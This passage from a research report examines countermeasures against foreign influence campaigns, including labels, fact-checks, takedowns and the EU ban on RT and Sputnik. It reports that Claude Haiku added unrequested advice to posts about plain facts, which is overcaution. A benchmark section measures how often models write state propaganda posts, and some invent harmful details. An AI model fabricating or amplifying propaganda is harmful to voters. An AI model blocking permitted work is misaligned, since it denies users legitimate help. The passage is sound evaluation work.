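Suppose a platform labels half of a sponsor's messages, a quarter of the people shown a label notice it, and those people are persuaded half as much as they would have been. The sponsor loses 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent, of its persuasive effect. Labelling has no benefit against covert accounts that nobody has identified, because none of their messages are labelled.

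Evidence from live platforms is hard to interpret because labels can coincide with other changes. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Twitter extended its state-media label to individual journalists. Aguerri, Santisteban and Miró-Llinares (2024), in *The fight against disinformation and its consequences*, forecast how many retweets those journalists would have received if their earlier trend had continued. The forecasts were on average about 5,300 retweets higher than the actual numbers. But Twitter also stopped recommending labelled accounts to other users, which would reduce retweets even if nobody read the label. A few days later, it withheld RT and Sputnik in Europe, and Russia restricted access to Twitter.

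Likes and reposts for 12 Russian, Chinese and Iranian outlets rose by 70 per cent in the 90 days after Twitter dropped the labels in April 2023, according to a NewsGuard analysis described in The Hill's *Russia, China, Iran state media see boost on X*. The rise may mean that the labels had worked, but Twitter's recommendations are at least as likely an explanation. Fortune (2023) reports that Twitter had also lifted its ban on automatically promoting these accounts, and DFRLab's *State-controlled media experience sudden Twitter gains after unannounced platform policy change* (2023) found that two of RT's largest accounts had begun gaining followers rapidly in late March, more than three weeks before the labels disappeared.

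Labels can also be wrong or unfair. Shortly before dropping its media labels, Twitter described the American broadcaster NPR as "state-affiliated media", the same term it used for Chinese and Russian propaganda outlets. DW's *Twitter removes 'government-funded' media labels* (2023) links the removal to conflicts with several broadcasters. Labelling an independent newsroom this way harms its reputation and could also make people take accurate labels less seriously.

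### Showing where an account is based

State-media labels do nothing about accounts that pretend to be local, but showing an account's country might help. Chuai and colleagues found that X's location display reduced posting by 13.1 per cent among accounts that claimed to be in America but were shown to be elsewhere. Posting fell by 29 per cent for accounts in Africa and 24 per cent for those in Asia, with no detectable change for those in Europe. Many of the European accounts may belong to Americans who moved there. Replies to Americans fell by about 10 per cent, and hostile replies to them by 17 per cent.

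This effect grew over the first four weeks and then stayed fairly stable until the study ended ten weeks later. But the display had no detectable effect on engagement per post, perhaps because X puts the location on a profile page, which people seldom open before replying. Fewer posts should mean less exposure, though nothing in the study suggests that the remaining posts were less persuasive.

It is also unclear how much of this affected foreign governments' campaigns rather than scammers. Only one account in the sample had the location "Russian Federation", though Russian operators may have disguised their location or hired people elsewhere, as they did in Africa.

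The location display can be easy to evade. Dawn's *New X feature reveals surprising origins of Trump 'fan accounts'* (2025) describes two supposedly Scottish independence supporters whose profiles showed they were using X through an Iranian version of its Android app. Both soon changed their settings to display only a region. Fortune (2025) reports that some users wrongly accused Americans of posting from abroad, in several cases with faked screenshots. Researchers quoted by Michigan Public (2025) warned against judging an account by its location alone, because the data can be unreliable.

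China's experience suggests that a more prominent display could have worse side effects. In April 2022 Weibo, the country's largest microblogging site, began showing each commenter's province, or country if they were abroad. Officially, this was partly to counter foreign influence. Yang and Xu (2025), in *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, tracked comments on 165 government and media accounts and found no fall in comments from overseas.

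Chinese users, however, largely stopped commenting on other provinces' affairs. Such comments fell from 6.10 to 0.42 per post, according to a summary of the same name by SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford. The main reason seems to be that other users abused commenters over where they came from. Overseas commenters on Weibo were not necessarily pretending to be in China, so this was a weaker test of deterrence than the one on X. But it shows that a measure meant for foreigners can silence domestic users instead.

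In an experiment described in *Combating Disinformation or Reinforcing Cognitive Bias*, the displayed location of a Weibo poster influenced whether people thought the information was authentic. Displaying locations could help readers recognise a fake local witness, but it could equally lead them to dismiss a real witness who lives abroad.

### Fact-checks

Fact-checks have better evidence behind them than state-media tags. In the 2022 Twitter experiment, a label saying that independent fact-checkers had found a claim false lowered its average accuracy rating from 1.92 to 1.73 on a four-point scale, equivalent to about one person in five lowering their rating by a full point. The label was blue and appeared directly below the tweet, and 52 per cent of participants recalled it. The label did not measurably reduce belief in true tweets.

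Chuai and colleagues cite field studies in which corrections written by other users reduced the spread of misleading posts. These studies measured sharing, while the Twitter experiment measured belief in particular claims. Neither shows whether a person who learns that a story about a politician is false returns to their earlier opinion of the politician.

A fact-check can also come too late. The false accusation against James Talarico had over 850,000 views within a day, and many viewers will have seen it before any correction existed. Some propaganda contains no false claims to correct. The Chinese state videos that shifted opinion in 19 countries were slanted but accurate, so a fact-checker would have had to rate their claims as true.

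### Warnings before exposure

Teaching people in advance to recognise manipulation avoids the delay of checking each claim. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages to find recurring methods of persuasion, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. It then used the results to develop briefings and tested them on 749 American adults. The full briefing described these methods, gave people practice in spotting them, and reminded them that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false.

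Participants rated how believable they found 20 claims on a scale from 1 to 7. AI had written all the false ones. The researchers measured the gap between ratings of true and false claims, which is wider when people are better at telling them apart. The full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The result was better for unfamiliar subjects, where the gap widened by 0.42 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 for familiar ones. This could be useful against foreign campaigns that exploit events in places their audience knows little about. But the interval only just excludes zero, and with about 150 people in each group, another experiment could easily produce a much smaller estimate. People also showed little sign of using the lesson, mentioning a method they had learned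 about in only 4.1 per cent of their explanations for their ratings of false claims, compared with 1.3 per cent without the briefing.

The main danger of such training is that it makes people doubt everything. Guo and colleagues cite a reanalysis of games that teach manipulation techniques, which found that players became more sceptical without getting better at distinguishing true from false. Guo and colleagues' own briefings did not have this effect, and belief in true claims was almost identical in all the groups.

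The briefing's reminder that persuasive claims can be true may be important, though the evidence for this comes from an AI model. When the researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the list of methods without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its ratings of false claims did not fall. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher and false ones lower. Human participants who learned the methods without the reminder did not become more doubtful of true claims, so the model's response is a poor guide to how people react.

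Participants rated the claims straight after the briefing, so the experiment can't show whether a voter who takes a course in September would still remember it when a fake video appears in late October.

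## What bans, takedowns and sanctions do to operators

Labels and warnings leave foreign content online. AI companies, platforms and governments can also act against the operators by refusing to help them, removing their accounts or banning their outlets. These measures often disrupt an operation, and investigators can usually document the disruption, but they have much less evidence that it stops people's opinions from being swayed.

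| Measure | Did the operation stop? | Did it lose reach? | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's refusal to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi | No | No sign of it | It never stopped |
| Removal of that campaign's accounts | No | Probably | Yes, within weeks |
| EU ban on RT and Sputnik | Sputnik France closed, but RT kept publishing | Yes, at least at first | Yes, on copied websites and other platforms |
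| Closure of the Moldovan website Gagauznews | Only the website | Unknown | Yes, partly under a new name |

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

The ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement worked on what the user called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics in China and abroad. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help discredit Takaichi, who had criticised China's human-rights record in Inner Mongolia, but ChatGPT refused. The user's draft plan included negative comments about her, complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, and posts to stir up anger about living costs and American tariffs.

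At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report that followed the same plan, except for a part about Inner Mongolia. The refusal had therefore done little to hinder the operators. They already had a plan and, according to the user's other reports, hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models.

The progress report named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which OpenAI then found on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. Hardly anyone had seen the posts. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. No version of the campaign's video on one YouTube channel had more than four views by 28 November.

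According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. The removals could explain the tiny audience, but OpenAI could examine only what was still online, and the removed accounts may have reached more people. The campaign might also have failed without any removals, as many networks of new accounts do.

The operators carried on. In November, accounts posted the same memes under a new version of the hashtag, in more natural Japanese. One X account that joined in had last posted in January, with insults aimed at the dissident known as Teacher Li.

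The user also described using platforms' rules against critics. Operators said they had provoked Hui Bo, a Chinese user of X, into arguing with them and then filed thousands of reports about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that the operators had sent the reports, but X had restricted Hui's account by late November, and searches for him brought up fake accounts with his name and photo. This tactic would become easier if platforms removed accounts faster and with less checking.

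### Which models will write the posts

A refusal matters less if another model will comply. For their July 2026 benchmark, Quelle and colleagues collected about a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. Software picked out claims that would do serious harm if false and widely believed, and dropped those that a fact-check found to be true. Each week the researchers gave 17 models 50 of the remaining claims and asked for social media posts in four ways, from a plain request to an instruction to act as a news influencer or campaigner.

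A model complied if its post repeated the claim at full strength or made it more harmful. Another AI model scored the posts and agreed with human judges 92 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested the models on 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 accurate claims that were critical of China.

| Model | Complied with state-linked claims | Complied with uncontroversial facts | Complied with accurate criticism of China |
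|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 10% | 72% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 49% | 96% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 54% | 97% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 63% | 98% | 90% |
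| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite (Google) | 65% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 78% | 97% | 97% |
| Ministral 3B (Mistral) | 88% | 95% | 94% |
| Ministral 8B (Mistral) | 89% | 97% | 98% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91% | 96% | 98% |

As the second column helps to show, Claude's low scores in the first partly reflect general caution about political posts, which also affects honest users. Haiku 4.5, for example, often added unrequested advice about journalism to posts about plain facts, which was scored as weakening the claim. Kimi K3 also looks cautious, but it complied with requests for accurate criticism of China even less often than with requests for state propaganda. Its developer blocked 55 of the 200 requests for such criticism before they reached the model.

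Models that comply can differ in how much harm they do. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but softened the claim in 35 per cent of its responses and never made it worse. The Ministral models made the claim worse in more than 60 per cent of their responses, often by inventing details.

The strictest AI companies can still make a campaign less convenient to run, and perhaps deny it their models' best writing. But refusals and bans may also push operators to run models privately instead.

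The benchmark can't show how often a model would refuse a request like the Takaichi plan, because each prompt was for a single post and none mentioned an influence operation. The prompts were all in English, and safeguards tend to be weaker in other languages. The benchmark measured whether models would write the posts, not whether the posts would persuade anyone.

### How quickly networks rebuild

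An operation can reuse accounts that nobody removes. *Foreign and domestic* (Buziashvili, 2026) describes 951 X accounts that took part in two Azerbaijani campaigns in 2024, one in January against the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly and one in May against France over its Pacific territory of New Caledonia. Most of the accounts that named Azerbaijan's ruling party in their profiles have since lost access to X.

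A suspension on one platform has little effect on an operator who already uses several. Operation Overload, a Russian campaign, used at least 75 fake Bluesky accounts to post about Moldova between April and June 2025, before Bluesky suspended them. In May it also began using 13 new TikTok accounts, whose videos drew nearly 3 million views. Buziashvili suspects that the operators inflated the view counts.

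Platforms can also act too late, as X did when it suspended the account that had accused James Talarico, or decline to act. Moldovan authorities asked TikTok to block 443 channels with a total of 1.2 million followers, and TikTok rejected most of the requests. Buziashvili treats this as a failure of accountability, and it may have been one, but a platform that blocked every channel on a government's list would also help less democratic governments silence their opponents. Governing parties can also be behind fake accounts. Meta removed networks linked to Georgia's ruling party in 2019, 2020 and 2023.

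The number of accounts or channels removed is a poor measure of how well removal works. A high number could mean that a platform is good at finding fake accounts, or that operators can replace them cheaply. Better measures would be how many people saw each network before its removal and how long its replacement took to reach as many.

### The EU ban on RT and Sputnik

On 2 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned RT and Sputnik from television, websites and social media. The EU's General Court upheld the ban that July as a proportionate restriction on free expression. Sputnik France shut down, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, but other branches moved. ISD's *Banning RT and Sputnik across Europe* found RT's German service on alternative platforms, with links to copycat accounts on mainstream ones.

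The best evidence on the ban's immediate effect comes from Twitter. Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026), in *Censorship in Democracy*, analysed 677,780 tweets about the war by users in five EU countries, and in Britain and Switzerland, where Twitter still showed the outlets. They divided users into those who had interacted with RT or Sputnik, or with someone who had, and those with no such connection. They then compared how the gap between the two groups changed inside and outside the EU, so that EU-wide events such as the arrival of Ukrainian refugees would not distort the result.

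The ban reduced pro-Russian posting by connected EU users by 21.7 per cent, from about 0.50 to 0.39 tweets a day. A simpler comparison of all EU users with those in Britain and Switzerland gave a fall of 13.6 per cent. Other frequent posters of pro-Russian content posted 14.5 per cent less, so they did not offset the fall. EU users also tweeted less about the subjects RT and Sputnik covered most each day, which suggests that some had been taking their ideas from the outlets.

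These results cover only two weeks because Britain introduced its own ban on 18 March, which ended the comparison. They also depend heavily on France. With France excluded, the estimated effect on connected users more than halved and was no longer statistically significant.

Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij (2024), in *Blocking the information war*, followed 492 Facebook groups in nine European countries for three months before and after the ban on RT and Sputnik. The groups regularly shared far-right, anti-vaccine or conspiracy material. Links to the two outlets collapsed, and links to other pro-Russian sites did not replace them. But among the 50 Telegram channels that the groups shared most, the number of pro-Russian ones rose from 7 to 14.

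The study had no comparison group outside the EU, so the war itself could explain the change on Telegram. The war is a much less likely explanation for the steep drop in links to RT and Sputnik, because mentions of the two outlets on Twitter fell by more than half in the EU after the ban but rose by about a third in Britain and Switzerland.

### Why the blocked sites stayed open

Two months after the EU banned RT and Sputnik, Euronews (2022) reported that users there could still see the outlets' articles on social media. ISD's *Holding the line* (2025) tested 58 web addresses belonging to banned Russian outlets through the three largest internet providers in each of six EU countries. The providers blocked access in only 247 of the 1,044 tests, or 24 per cent. Each German provider blocked between 25 and 33 of the addresses, while the Slovak providers blocked none.

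One reason is that the European Commission names the banned outlets but doesn't list their web addresses, so each internet provider has to work out what to block. The usual method of blocking is also weak. To load a site, a device asks a directory service for the number of the computer that hosts it, and a provider blocks the site by making its own directory withhold that number. A device that uses another company's directory avoids the block, sometimes without its owner having changed any settings.

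Five of the banned sites each had more than 50,000 visitors a month from Germany, even though German providers did the most blocking. ISD also found that roughly 2,450 accounts on X published about 49,100 posts linking to banned sites in May 2025. Neither figure measures how much of the outlets' audience remained, because ISD did not compare them with traffic before the ban.

The ban may also have reduced trust in the EU. Caesmann and colleagues surveyed 900 people in Germany, France and Italy and told half of them about the ban. That half rated the EU's commitment to free speech and independent media about 0.09 standard deviations lower than the other half, a small difference that chance could fairly easily have produced. ISD reported that conspiracy groups saw the ban as a sign that elites were hiding the truth, but it is unclear how many people came to believe this because of the ban.

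### A Moldovan outlet under a new name

In 2022, Moldova's security service closed the website of Gagauznews, an outlet covering the country's largely pro-Russian region of Gagauzia. The outlet continued on Telegram, where it already had a channel, and on other social media. Alliance4Europe's *Shor's Echo* later argued that EU sanctions probably required platforms to block the site. Meta and TikTok removed accounts belonging to the outlet after Alliance4Europe reported on it.

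DFRLab's *Gagauznews rebrands to launder sanctioned content into Moldova* (2026) reports that a TikTok channel then took the name Media Pulse Moldova in August 2025, and that a Facebook page and a YouTube channel with the same name appeared by December. The three accounts posted almost the same material as the Gagauznews accounts, including videos from banned Russian outlets. One TikTok post compared the two brands' private audience statistics, which only someone with access to both could have seen.

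By March 2026 the network had about 28,000 followers and 16.3 million views. DFRLab collected more than 43,000 of its posts, so they probably averaged fewer than 400 views each. DFRLab concluded that the rebranding had sustained the reach of banned Russian media. The network survived, but without audience figures from before the closure and the removals, nobody can tell whether it had lost reach.

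Operators can also prepare for a ban. DFRLab's *Unveiling the Russian infrastructure supporting the Moldova24 TV channel* (2025) found at least sixteen copies of Moldova24's website, kept so that another could take over if Moldova blocked one. Sanctions on hosting companies haven't always kept the sites they host offline. The day before Moldova's 2025 parliamentary election, Gagauznews promoted a new site that listed President Maia Sandu and other politicians as traitors. DFRLab's *Moldovan ‘Traitors’ portal linked to Russian cybercrime group* (2025) traced the site to Aeza Group, a Russian hosting company under American and British sanctions.

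Sanctions can still make it harder for operators to receive payments, buy services or travel, and none of these investigations measured those effects. But a new website costs very little, and AI has made it cheap to fill one with articles.

### Fewer posts and unchanged opinions

None of the studies of the RT and Sputnik ban measured whether people's views of Russia had changed. Someone who stops posting pro-Russian tweets may still hold pro-Russian views. The ban also had its largest effect on people close to the two outlets, many of whom presumably sympathised with Russia already. Reducing their exposure would prevent less persuasion than reducing undecided people's exposure by the same amount.

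The benefit also depends on how persuasive the content was. Suppose a campaign's posts would reach a million people and change the minds of 1,000 of them. Reducing exposure by 13.6 per cent across that audience would prevent 136 of those changes. Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* found only limited evidence that the Russian operations aimed at Moldova had influenced voters, so removing their accounts may have changed few votes.

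Taking the accounts down can still be worthwhile. Platforms may want to remove impostors whatever their effect on votes, and harassment can hurt its target without persuading anyone.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's entire presidential election on 6 December 2024, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had little support in most polls, had won the first round on 24 November with 23 per cent. Videos on TikTok had helped make him famous, yet he declared no campaign spending. On 4 December the president released intelligence summaries that described coordinated accounts, paid influencers and signs of a foreign state's involvement.

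The court relied on its constitutional duty to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. It reasoned that hidden funding and the exploitation of platforms' algorithms had given one candidate an unfair advantage, and that voters could not form their opinions freely if they did not know they were watching political advertising. This argument concerns the fairness of the campaign, so the court did not have to estimate how many votes had changed or prove that Russia was responsible.

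Many of the objections concerned procedure. The court had confirmed the first-round result only four days earlier, and it annulled the election on its own initiative, using intelligence that Georgescu had no real chance to contest. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone. It also said that courts should annul an election only if violations could have affected the result, which is hard to prove for online campaigning.

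The evidence of a foreign sponsor was disputed too. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. If so, some of the coordinated activity was domestic.

The annulment denied Georgescu a place in the run-off, and the authorities barred him from the repeat election in May 2025. But there is little sign that the annulment reversed any change in opinion. The nationalist George Simion, whom Georgescu supported, won 41 per cent of the vote in the new first round before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan. Researchers also remained concerned about coordinated accounts. An August 2025 investigation in DFRLab's *Electorate*, a collection of election investigations, covers a network of more than 200 accounts that had supported Georgescu and Simion for months.

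### Cuts to American agencies before the midterms

While European governments were banning outlets, the United States was closing or shrinking the offices that tracked foreign campaigns. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) describes changes at four agencies.

| Agency | Change before the 2026 midterms |
|---|---|
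| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Lost over 500 staff, about 30 per cent, by August 2025, then scaled back its Foreign Malign Influence Center and gave many of the centre's duties to other offices |
| FBI | Closed a task force that investigated foreign campaigns and shared information with states and social media companies |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Lost about a third of its workforce, reportedly including more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation about elections |
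| State Department | Closed the Global Engagement Center, which coordinated responses to foreign propaganda |

The administration argues that the programmes it closed were curtailing free speech, according to *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026). The concern is reasonable in principle, because investigators can mistake an American for a foreign operator, and a platform may find it hard to ignore a warning from the FBI. The White House also told Drozdiak that it was prosecuting election crimes and making election infrastructure more secure. Those steps may protect the voting process, but they don't replace the work of finding foreign propaganda.

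The Brennan Center, which campaigns for voting rights, argues that the cuts left the government underprepared just as AI was making foreign campaigns harder to detect. It says the government has a distinct advantage in detecting operations, and that splitting up the intelligence centre's duties has fragmented the work. Its best example is an Iranian effort against Trump that the intelligence office uncovered before an earlier election. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told Drozdiak that "as the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down".

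The cuts did not end detection. Intelligence agencies still assessed foreign influence efforts before the midterms, and Graphika, a private company, linked the Talarico video to a Russian campaign. Staff losses alone don't show whether a larger federal staff would have found the video sooner or warned voters more effectively. To find out, researchers would need to know when agencies found each campaign, before and after the cuts, and how many people had seen it by then. To test the free-speech argument, they would also need to know how many of Americans' lawful posts were removed by platforms because of federal warnings.
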